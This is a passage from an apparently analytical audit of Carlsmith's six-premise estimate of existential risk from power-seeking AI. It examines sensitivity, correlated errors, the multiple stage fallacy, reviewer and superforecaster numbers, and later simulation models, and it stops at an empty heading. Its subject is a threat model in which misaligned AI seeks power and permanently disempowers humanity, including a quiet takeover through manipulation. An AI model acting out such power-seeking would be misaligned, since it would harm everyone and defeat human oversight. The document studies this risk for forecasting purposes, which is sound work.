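Carlsmith reports in a footnote that when he tried "low-end" and "high-end" estimates for the premises, the total varied from about 1 to 40 percent. He treats this instability as a reason not to put much weight on his numbers, and adds that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying. He does not list the estimates he tried.

The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six published premise probabilities (the sixth root of their product) is 61 percent. Lowering that mean by 15 points, to 46 percent, reduces the product to 1 percent, and raising it by 25 points, to 86 percent, increases the product to 40 percent. Two well-informed people could easily differ by that much on a question like how hard alignment will be.

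To reach 40 percent, Carlsmith must have raised at least three premises, since certainty about both premise 3 and premise 5 would give only 32 percent. The low end could come from a single change, such as cutting premise 3 from 40 to 8 percent. Any product of probabilities has this asymmetry, because one very low input can bring the total close to zero, while raising one input to certainty only brings the total up to the product of the others.

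Carlsmith adds that sampling from distributions narrows the range a bit, but fails to capture some kinds of correlation. The narrowing is expected, because if each premise independently has an even chance of taking its low value, all six are low in only one draw out of 64. Someone who enters all the low values together is in effect assuming that the premises tend to be low together. The apparent width of the range therefore depends partly on an assumption about dependence.

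### Changing one premise at a time

The table below shows how the 5.1 percent estimate changes when the probability of one premise changes and the other five keep the values Carlsmith gave them. His argument is about APS systems, which are capable, able to plan, and strategically aware.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if the premise were certain | Total if it were ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
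| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder than tempting misalignment | 40% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes great damage | 65% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. It grows into permanent disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The total is most sensitive to premise 3, on how hard alignment is, and premise 5, on whether people could contain AI systems that had already done great damage. Raising either probability to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5, while raising premise 6 to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point. A critic who wants to change Carlsmith's answer will therefore get furthest by arguing about premise 3 or 5.

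This test measures how much doubt Carlsmith expressed about each premise, but not how unsure he was of the probability he assigned to it. The six premises have equal proportional influence, since halving any one probability halves the total. The EPA describes sensitivity analysis as an attempt to rank inputs by how much they contribute to the variability or uncertainty of the output. That ranking requires a plausible range for each input. A premise at 80 percent that could easily be 20 deserves more attention than one at 40 percent that is surely between 35 and 45. Carlsmith's unpublished low and high estimates would supply these ranges.

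### Dependence between events and between errors

Dependence can enter the six-premise model in two ways, and the model deals with only one of them.

The first is dependence between the events. Suppose that Carlsmith had given six unconditional probabilities, each estimated without assuming the others. Multiplying them would then be correct only if the events were independent. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) uses a rule from the mathematician Fréchet that shows how much can go wrong otherwise. For two events E and F with unknown dependence,

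max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F)).

The rule, extended to six events with Carlsmith's numbers, allows any joint probability from 0 to 40 percent. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, since the identity P(E and F) = P(E) × P(F given E) is exact however closely the events are connected.

The second is dependence between the assessor's errors. Each number is a guess, and one mistaken belief can distort several guesses. If alignment is harder than Carlsmith thinks, his 40 percent for premise 3 is too low. His numbers for premises 4 and 5 are probably too low as well, because more of the deployed systems would be dangerous and people would have more trouble correcting them.

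An example with invented ranges shows the size of the effect. Premise 3 is either 20 or 60 percent, premise 4 is either 45 or 85 percent, and premise 5 is either 20 or 60 percent, with the two values equally likely in each case. The averages match Carlsmith's estimates of 40, 65 and 40 percent. The other three premises stay fixed, and their product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.494.

If the three premises vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations, and the mean of the eight totals is 5.1 percent. Now suppose that a single cause, such as how hard alignment proves to be, makes all three low or all three high:

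- Alignment is easy: 0.494 × 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.9 percent
- Alignment is hard: 0.494 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 15.1 percent

The mean of these two cases is 8.0 percent, although the range and average of each premise are exactly as before.

It may seem odd that conditional probabilities don't prevent this. They would, if the assessor updated them fully. At the outset, easy and hard alignment are equally likely. Premise 3 is three times as probable when alignment is hard, so learning that premise 3 is true raises the probability of the hard case from 50 to 75 percent. Premise 4 should then get 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 45 = 75 percent instead of 65. Learning that premise 4 is also true raises the hard case to 85 percent, and premise 5 should get 54 percent instead of 40. With these inputs the product is

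0.494 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.080,

which matches the 8.0 percent.

Carlsmith's estimate therefore needs such a correction only if his 65 and 40 percent don't fully take premise 3 into account. If they already reflect what he would learn about the difficulty of alignment if premise 3 were true, 5.1 percent is the right product. If they reflect only what he knew in 2021, it is too low. Carlsmith did some updating, since he writes that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once he assumes premises 2 and 3. But he also lists the difficulty of imagining oneself updating on the earlier premises as a possible bias, and his explanations don't show how much of the update he made.

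The EPA anticipated this situation. Under Principle 14, analysts who suspect a dependence but lack the data to determine it should try a range of assumed dependencies and report how the findings change. For the invented ranges, such a report could look like this:

| Assumed link between premises 3, 4 and 5 | Mean total | Chance that the total is below 1% | Chance that it is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
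| Premise 5 is high when the other two are low, and the reverse | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 5.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| An even chance of no link or one common cause | 6.6% | 31% | 31% |
| One common cause | 8.0% | 50% | 50% |

With these ranges, the mean stays between 3.9 and 8.0 percent under any pattern of dependence. The chance of a high total is much less certain and could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. According to Principle 14, dependence matters most at the upper end of a distribution, and Ferson gives a similar example from ordinary risk analysis. He multiplies two quantities whose distributions he knows well and calculates how often the product exceeds a threshold. The answer is 6.5 percent if the quantities are independent, but without that assumption it could be anything from zero to 25 percent. Most simulation software of the time assumed independence by default, and Ferson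 asks what could justify this "other than computational convenience".

He also warns that trying every correlation coefficient from −1 to +1 still explores only a small part of the possible dependencies, because correlation captures just one simple kind. An analyst learns more by naming a possible common cause, such as the difficulty of alignment here, and working out what follows from it.

### The multiple stage fallacy

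Some critics suspect that the number of premises itself lowers the overall estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. As van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent.

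By the same logic, Trump's chance should have been 25 percent once he had passed four stages. Yudkowsky reports that prediction markets then put it at 74 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances at the fifth should be better too. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low initial figure may have been reasonable, and says the error was in the probabilities for the later stages. Yudkowsky's first remedy, which Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is to multiply conditional probabilities, assuming at each stage that every earlier stage succeeded. The same update raised 65 and 40 percent to 75 and 54 percent in the alignment example.

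The fallacy also covers people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose someone assigns every premise about 61 percent, the geometric mean of Carlsmith's six estimates, however the argument is divided. Three premises then multiply to 23 percent, six to 5 percent and nine to 1 percent. Nearly certain premises also lower the result. A commenter under Carlsmith's post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that a forecaster too modest to go above 99 percent will lose about a tenth of the total to ten irrelevant factors, such as the universe not having ended in the meantime.

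Carlsmith tried to guard against this with the three-premise version in his appendix, which gives 4.6 percent. The geometric mean per premise falls from 61 to 36 percent, as it should if both versions describe the same risk, but he had set out to keep the versions consistent. He also restated both versions in terms of things going well, but he used the exact complements of his original numbers (for example, 35 percent that APS systems will not be feasible instead of 65 percent that they will), so the restated versions could hardly have given a different answer. A better test would be to randomly assign some forecasters to three premises and others to six, and compare their totals.

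Carlsmith acknowledges that his conclusion could be true even if one of his premises is false, and he describes estimates based on the premises as lower bounds. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems that don't meet his definition of APS might still seek power. But he thinks the premises capture his main uncertainties, and says he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false.

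Carlsmith replies to the general charge that some outcomes do require many things to happen. An author who uses few premises, or who forecasts the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions it depends on. In a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he accepts that the worry is legitimate but does not think the solution is to give up decomposition. Van Gelder relates the fallacy to the opposite mistake, which people allegedly make, of failing to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events.

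*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that arguments listing many alternative routes to disaster have the opposite weakness. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is 18 percent, but someone who guesses 5 percent for each will get 40 percent. Counting the premises is therefore a poor way to detect bias. It is better to check whether the author properly accounted for the earlier premises in each estimate and was willing to go close to 0 or 100 percent where the evidence called for it.

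### Twelve reviewers of the same argument

Another way to test an estimate is to have other people make it. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews with a summary of the numbers. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The product column in the table is recalculated from the reviewers' answers.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
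|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (without 6) | 2% |
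| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith (2021)* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5.1%* | *5%* |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
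| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. Without the two lowest totals, the highest is still about 190 times the lowest. Half of the twelve totals fall outside the 1 to 40 percent range that Carlsmith got by varying his own inputs. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the spread is weak evidence of how a wider group would answer. But it shows that an author who tests only values he finds plausible can greatly underestimate how much others will disagree.

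The reviews also provide the ranges that the one-at-a-time test lacked. The next table shows the results of Carlsmith's calculation when each premise in turn is set to the lowest and highest answers from the ten reviewers other than Soares and Anonymous 2, while his other five numbers stay fixed.

| Premise | Lowest and highest answer | Carlsmith's total with those answers | The same without Thorstad |
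|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% and 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
| 2 | 20% and 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% | 3.2% to 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% and 80% | 0.01% to 10.3% | 1.9% to 10.3% |
| 4 | 10% and 95% | 0.8% to 7.5% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% and 95% | 0.06% to 12.2% | 2.6% to 12.2% |
| 6 | 50% and 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% | 2.7% to 5.3% |

Premises 3 and 5 again have the widest ranges, but their very low ends come from Thorstad alone. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Without his estimates, the highest and lowest totals differ about fivefold for premises 3 and 5, and by more than that for premises 1 and 4. In percentage points, premises 3 and 5 still produce the widest spread. Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 therefore all matter a good deal, and 3 and 5 are the most likely to produce a high total.

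The same ten reviewers' answers also provide some evidence on dependence. Reviewers who gave premise 3 a high probability tended to do the same for premise 5, with a correlation of 0.81, or 0.68 without Thorstad. Premise 4 is less strongly correlated with premise 3 (0.20) and premise 5 (0.33). This pattern affects the averages in the same way as in the invented example. Multiplying the ten reviewers' average answers to the first five premises gives a 6.6 percent chance of permanent disempowerment. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the ten products gives 10.9 percent.

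Ten hand-picked people are a small sample, and a link between different people's opinions differs from a link between one person's errors. Still, the reviewers' comments suggest that a common cause might be expectations about warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people in time. Kokotajlo observed that much of the optimism comes down to, or goes along with, expecting warning shots, and he thought there were many ways to end up without suitable ones. Anonymous 1, who gave premise 4 only 10 percent, was optimistic that warning shots and the reactions to them would prevent major failures. Anyone who is wrong about warning shots will probably be wrong about several premises.

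### Direct estimates that exceed the product

Two reviewers said the product of their premise probabilities did not match what they believed. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he put the risk at 65 percent and cited the multiple stage fallacy as part of the reason. Garfinkel wrote in the discussion under Carlsmith's post that he was surprised his product was only 0.4 percent, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased him downwards, even if the argument does have that structure.

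In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but considers that number much too low. He prefers to reverse the argument and treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. He also merged several premises, which may explain part of his high total, although his expectation that civilisation will respond incompetently would raise it however the premises were divided.

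These cases fit Yudkowsky's account, but they don't show which number is wrong. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly may be neglecting the steps it requires, as Carlsmith warns. When a product and a direct estimate disagree, it helps to go back through the premises and find the one the forecaster no longer believes. A forecaster who cannot find one should doubt the direct estimate.

### What superforecasters gave for the same premises

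Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters first answered alone, then worked as a team on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. The final medians come from an updating round in May 2023.

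| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecaster median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The totals don't show where the two sets of estimates differ. The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make than tempting but dangerous ones (42 percent against 21). But they were far more optimistic about the last three premises, for which their medians multiply to 0.5 percent, against his 25. Premise 5 accounts for the largest part of the gap. Replacing only Carlsmith's estimate for that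 premise with their 5 percent reduces his total to 0.6 percent.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ over premise 6, but he regards that premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without premise 6, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment and Carlsmith's numbers imply 5.4 percent, so they still disagree about tenfold on what will happen.

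The superforecasters' stated total is 1 percent, five times the 0.2 percent product of their medians for the premises. The survey asked them directly about the multiple stage fallacy, and whether their products differed from the probability they would have given otherwise. Medians can produce such a gap without any error in reasoning, even though it looks like the same pattern as with Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. For example, if one forecaster answers 20 and 80 percent on two premises, a second answers 80 and 20, and a third answers 20 and 20, the median for each premise is 20 percent and the product of the medians is 4 percent. The forecasters' own products are 16, 16 and 4 percent, with a median of 16. The individual answers, which Good Judgment has made public, are better evidence about the fallacy than the medians.

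The superforecasters' median probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 was 80 percent, but their median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same year was only 40 percent. These medians are also hard to reconcile. Carlsmith notes that they are technically compatible because APS systems and AGI are defined differently, but leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. If the forecasters had much weaker systems in mind when they answered premise 1, this could also explain some of their optimism about premises 4 and 5, since weaker systems are easier to contain.

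Carlsmith lowered his own confidence only a little after seeing these results. He hadn't found the written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He does allow that superforecasters may be better at weighing familiar considerations, which would not necessarily show in what they wrote.

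### Grades under Conditions 3 and 4

These grades apply to the 2021 estimate. The outside reviews help readers judge it, but they do not change what Carlsmith's report contains.

| Item | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 3** | | |
| Presenting and discussing a sensitivity result | Met | |
| Inputs behind the range of 1 to 40 percent | Recoverable | The low-end and high-end estimate for each premise |
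| Ranking the premises by their contribution to uncertainty | Needs new work | A justified range for each premise, and the effect of each range on the total |
| Effect of the number of premises | Needs new work | A comparison between forecasters who see different versions of the argument |
| **Condition 4** | | |
| Dependence between the events | Met | |
| Discussion of dependence between errors | Met | |
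| Effect of that dependence on the total | Needs new work | Totals under several assumed common causes |

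## Auditing the published simulations of the six-premise model

Carlsmith's 5 percent is the product of six single numbers, so it has no distributions to display and no random draws to check. Conditions 5 to 7 become important once somebody replaces those numbers with distributions. They cover the display of distributions, numerical stability and comparison with a single-value calculation.

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, published such a simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). He entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose central estimate was a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. The fund had said that a figure such as 3 percent would substantially change its direction. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 percent, and he argued that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

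### How the simulation draws its inputs

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest's subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked respondents to assume that somebody had built AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a question to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse.

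| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
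| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 = 0.187,

which matches the 18.7 percent that Bates reports. The nearest equivalent from Carlsmith is 7.9 percent, his total with premise 1 taken as certain, but his figure keeps the 2070 deadline.

For the simulation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, the computer picks an answer at random from all the respondents, regardless of whose answers it picked for the other questions. It then multiplies the six answers and stores the product. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. If everyone answered every question, there would be about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and nearly all of them would mix the views of several people.

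Bates also changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent so that he could convert probabilities to odds, since certainty has no finite odds. He left other extreme answers alone, so someone who answered 99.9 percent counts as more certain than someone who answered 100. He calls this inelegant but harmless to the simulation, though whether it is harmless depends on which average of the results one takes. Suppose one of 42 respondents answered 0 percent to one question but meant one in a billion. Using one in a billion instead of 1 percent would lower the geometric mean of the products by about a third, while the arithmetic mean would barely change.

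### Six results from the same answers

When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2 percent. He took its closeness to 18.7 percent as a sign that people's answers were consistent. Readers of the essay then asked him for other averages of the same survey, and his replies show where the 1.6 percent comes from.

Most of his published averages are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80 percent has odds of 4. The average of n answers is the nth root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. The table compares this average with the arithmetic mean.

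| Order of calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each premise, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply answers drawn from different people, then average (the simulation) | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The simulation leaves the arithmetic mean at 9.7 percent because, when inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The large fall, from 18.7 to 1.6 percent, occurs only with the geometric mean of odds, which pulls the result towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is closer. It gives 97 percent for answers of 50 and 99.9 percent, and 3 percent for answers of 50 and 0.1 percent, where the arithmetic means are 75 and 25 percent. Averaging before multiplying therefore tends to raise the result, because most of the average answers to the premises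 are well above 50 percent, and averaging after multiplying lowers it, because the products are mostly small.

Bates gives a different explanation, based on the same asymmetry as Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent. One low draw makes a product small, and no high draw can make up for it. This explains why so many of the simulated products are small. But high draws also raise the products that contain no low draw, and the two effects cancel exactly in the arithmetic mean.

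In the bottom row, which keeps each person's answers together, the arithmetic mean is 17.3 percent. Drawing answers from different people lowers it by almost half. A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters, one answering 10 percent to all six questions and the other 99 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94 percent, for an arithmetic mean of 47 percent. If the computer mixes answers from the two forecasters, the mean drops to 2.6 percent, even though their answers haven't changed. Carlsmith's reviewers also tended to give high or low answers on several premises at once.

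Bates acknowledged in the essay that his method fails when the inputs are correlated. In the discussion he published the correlations between the survey answers, which were stronger than chance would produce, mostly for the alignment question. He thought the method might be understating the result by about half, but considered this tolerable when people are uncertain by a factor of ten. That is a reasonable defence of a rough calculation, but a possible error of that size makes the 1.6 percent figure a poor reason to revise a rival estimate by a factor of a few.

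The replies also undermine his consistency check. When both are averaged the same way, using the geometric mean of odds, the direct answers come to 23.2 percent and the products of each person's own answers come to 2.3 percent. A few very low answers may explain much of this tenfold gap, and some respondents skipped questions. Still, Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's direct estimates were also higher than their products.

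### The average that measures expected harm

In the earlier example of easy and hard alignment, the risk is equally likely to be 0.9 or 15.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 8.0 percent, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 15.1) = 3.7 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.9 percent.

Imagine 2,000 worlds, half of each kind. Catastrophe strikes in about 9 of the thousand safer worlds and 151 of the thousand more dangerous ones, which makes 160 in all, or 8.0 percent. Someone who relied on the geometric mean would expect only 74. If a catastrophe causes harm H, the expected harm is

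0.5 × 0.009 × H + 0.5 × 0.151 × H = 0.080 × H.

An expected-harm calculation therefore needs the arithmetic mean.

Several commenters made this objection to Bates. One noted that 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds in his results have a risk above 35 percent. The overall probability must therefore be at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percent, so it cannot be 1.6 percent. Another described a bet on two coins that both have to land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2 or 98 percent chance of landing heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Using the arithmetic mean of 25 percent, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent, which implies an average loss of about $11 and would lead a bettor to turn down a good bet.

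Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and that his real argument was against relying on any single average. Some forecasting researchers favour the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions on one question, because it has done well in tests against other averages. But pooling opinions is a different task from averaging over the risks one might face. Each of the 5,000 products in Bates's simulation represents a possible world with its own level of risk, and he interprets them that way when he says that about half of them are safe.

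### What the simulated spread represents

Bates also gave a practical reason to care about the whole distribution. In his example, the average house in a neighbourhood has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, but houses wired by a bad electrician have a 50 percent chance and the rest have 1 percent. An owner who learns this should find out who did the wiring, because the best response is to sell or rewire if it was the bad electrician and to do very little if it wasn't. Bates argued that funders should likewise spend more on learning whether AI risk is high or low, and should prepare a strategy for each case.

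This argument works if the spread corresponds to something one could discover. A commenter doubted that Bates's spread does, and gave the example of two people who both put the chance of survival at 50 percent. One thinks a coin flip in 2040 will decide the outcome. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, but doesn't know which. Research could tell the second person a great deal but couldn't help the first, and the survey would record the same number for both.

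The EPA would call the differences between the 42 respondents' answers variability, but Bates uses them to represent uncertainty about a single outcome. If all 42 had been completely unsure and had answered 50 percent to every question, his simulation would have shown no spread. Some respondents told him that they had complicated answers with two peaks, which the form didn't let them enter. A survey that asked each person for a range would let an analyst separate variability from each respondent's uncertainty, as Condition 5 requires where possible.

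Bates displays his results better. He plots the products as bars and as a curve on a logarithmic scale, and for every premise he compares the answers that produced low-risk products with those that produced high-risk ones. The comparison suggests that the most informative question about how control could be lost is whether people could contain a system that had started to gain power. He promised to release the anonymised individual survey answers, which readers would need to check the shape of each input.

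### Adding a race between alignment and catastrophe

In a follow-up essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Bates kept the averages but changed the structure of the model. He compared the six-premise model to a hurdles race with one runner, where all that matters is whether AI clears every hurdle. In his new version, AI races against the discovery of an alignment solution good enough to end the risk and against an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. Whichever of the three finishes first makes the other two irrelevant.

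The simulation draws dates for the events from the same 2022 survey and keeps the probability of passing each step fixed at its average, so Bates can attribute any change in the result to the race. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8 percent without the race to 6.7 percent with it, because a competing event comes first in about a third of the cases. Respondents' median dates were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. A model built on those medians would always put catastrophe first, even though about a fifth of the individual respondents expected alignment to come first.

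Bates used ordinary means this time and got a baseline of 9.8 percent, six times the headline figure in his earlier essay. Both figures come from the same respondents, so the difference shows how much the earlier result depended on the choice of average.

The reduction to 6.7 percent depends on what respondents assumed. They may have lowered their estimates of the chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity because researchers might solve alignment in time. If so, the race in the model subtracts that possibility a second time. Bates had noticed a similar ambiguity about other catastrophes, which some respondents assumed would not occur and others allowed for. The model also treats alignment as a single event that reduces the risk to zero, and treats anyone who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible. Bates acknowledged that a gradual process might be more realistic.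 When he tried a version in which a reliable test for misalignment could also prevent catastrophe, the risk fell much further.

These experiments support his broader complaint that writers on AI risk argue about the inputs and neglect the structure. But a more detailed structure also needs more inputs, and nobody has better evidence about when alignment might be solved than about the original premises.

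### Second-order distributions in the Analytica model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which turns arguments about AI risk into explicit models, built another version of Carlsmith's calculation in the modelling software Analytica. Anyone can open it in a browser, set probabilities for the six premises with sliders, and compare the result with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Users can also inspect the formulas and display every distribution as a graph or table, so the model meets much of Condition 5.

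The model puts a distribution over each premise's probability, which the project calls meta-uncertainty. It converts the reviewers' answers to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to them. The curve is centred on the median answer, or on a single person's answer if the user prefers, and its width depends on how much the reviewers disagree. The model then draws a value for each premise and multiplies the values.

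The project presents the result as the spread of expert opinion. On that interpretation, with all the reviewers selected, about 10 percent of experts would put the risk above 17 percent, and about 5 percent would put it above 27 percent. Three of the twelve reviewers, or 25 percent, gave totals above 27 percent. Twelve people are too few to establish that the model understates the share of high estimates, but it may do so because it draws the premises independently, as Bates did, and so mixes pessimistic answers with optimistic ones more often than the reviewers did.

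The project handled the question of averages better than Bates had. Starting from Carlsmith's own numbers, the median total falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent as the user widens the distributions, but the mean hardly changes. The project explained this with the identity

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and cov(x, y), the covariance, is zero when the inputs are independent. A case with two premises shows the pattern. Each has an average probability of 40 percent, and its two possible values are equally likely.

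| Possible values of each premise | Mean of the product | Median of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 40% only | 16% | 16% |
| 20% or 60% | 16% | 12% |
| 5% or 75% | 16% | 3.75% |

The effect reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold. If humanity survives only when two safeguards both work, and each safeguard has the same probabilities as in the table, the mean risk is 84 percent in every row, while the median risk rises from 84 to 96 percent. An analyst who reported medians could therefore make the same ignorance look reassuring or alarming by choosing whether to model the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. According to MTAIR, the apparent fall in risk is an illusion for decisions based on expected harm.

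They also explain why the method was legitimate for alien civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, so they needed to know how much of their distribution for the number of civilisations lay below one. A wide distribution can have a high average and still leave a large chance of none. For AI, the distribution is already over a probability, and the overall chance of catastrophe is its mean.

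### Weighting the argument against outside evidence

The Analytica model also allows for the possibility that Carlsmith's whole argument is unreliable. Users rate how strongly some broader considerations support the risk, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). These considerations include how often past predictions of doom have failed, how well futurists have predicted the future, and what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than them. Users then choose how much weight to give these outside views relative to the six premises.

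The weights can affect the result as much as a premise can. Suppose the six premises give 5.1 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent. A simple weighted average is 4.1 percent if the premises count three times as heavily, and 3.1 percent if the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more weight than the default did, partly because financial markets had not reacted as though transformative AI were close. Neither the participants nor the project based the ratio on the track record of such arguments, so its justification under Condition 5 is still weak.

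Participants also questioned the structure that the model inherits from Carlsmith. A trillion dollars of damage seemed to them an unnatural stage in a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They pointed out that premise 3 could be true in a world that also contained well-behaved AI systems, which might help defend people against the others. Some wanted to split the premise in two, with separate probabilities for building misaligned systems and for the difficulty of building aligned ones. The project has discussed shortening Carlsmith's argument and running, alongside his model, another in which survival requires several successes. Bates had already tried using four premises instead of six, which produced fewer extremely low products but left the geometric mean largely the same.

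### Meyer's automated version

Meyer's AMTAIR, a successor to the MTAIR work, uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. The software first extracts the claims and the links between them, which a person can check before it adds probabilities. Its network for Carlsmith's report represents the 5 percent as conditional on his assumptions. This makes the argument easier to inspect and change, but adds no evidence for its inputs.

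Meyer proposes several ways to handle dependence, including adding a node for a shared cause and calculating upper and lower bounds under different correlations. An analyst could use such a node to represent the difficulty of alignment as a common influence on premises 3, 4 and 5. Neither Bates's simulation nor the Analytica model does this.

Automation also introduces a new kind of instability, because a language model may extract different links from the same passage on different runs, particularly where an author leaves a connection unstated. Meyer suggests that agreement between differently built systems would indicate robustness, and that disagreement would often reveal a real ambiguity in the text. He proposes adversarial tests for the system, such as circular arguments and contradictory probabilities, but leaves empirical validation to future work. For an automated model, Condition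 6 should cover repeated extraction as well as repeated random draws.

### What numerical stability shows

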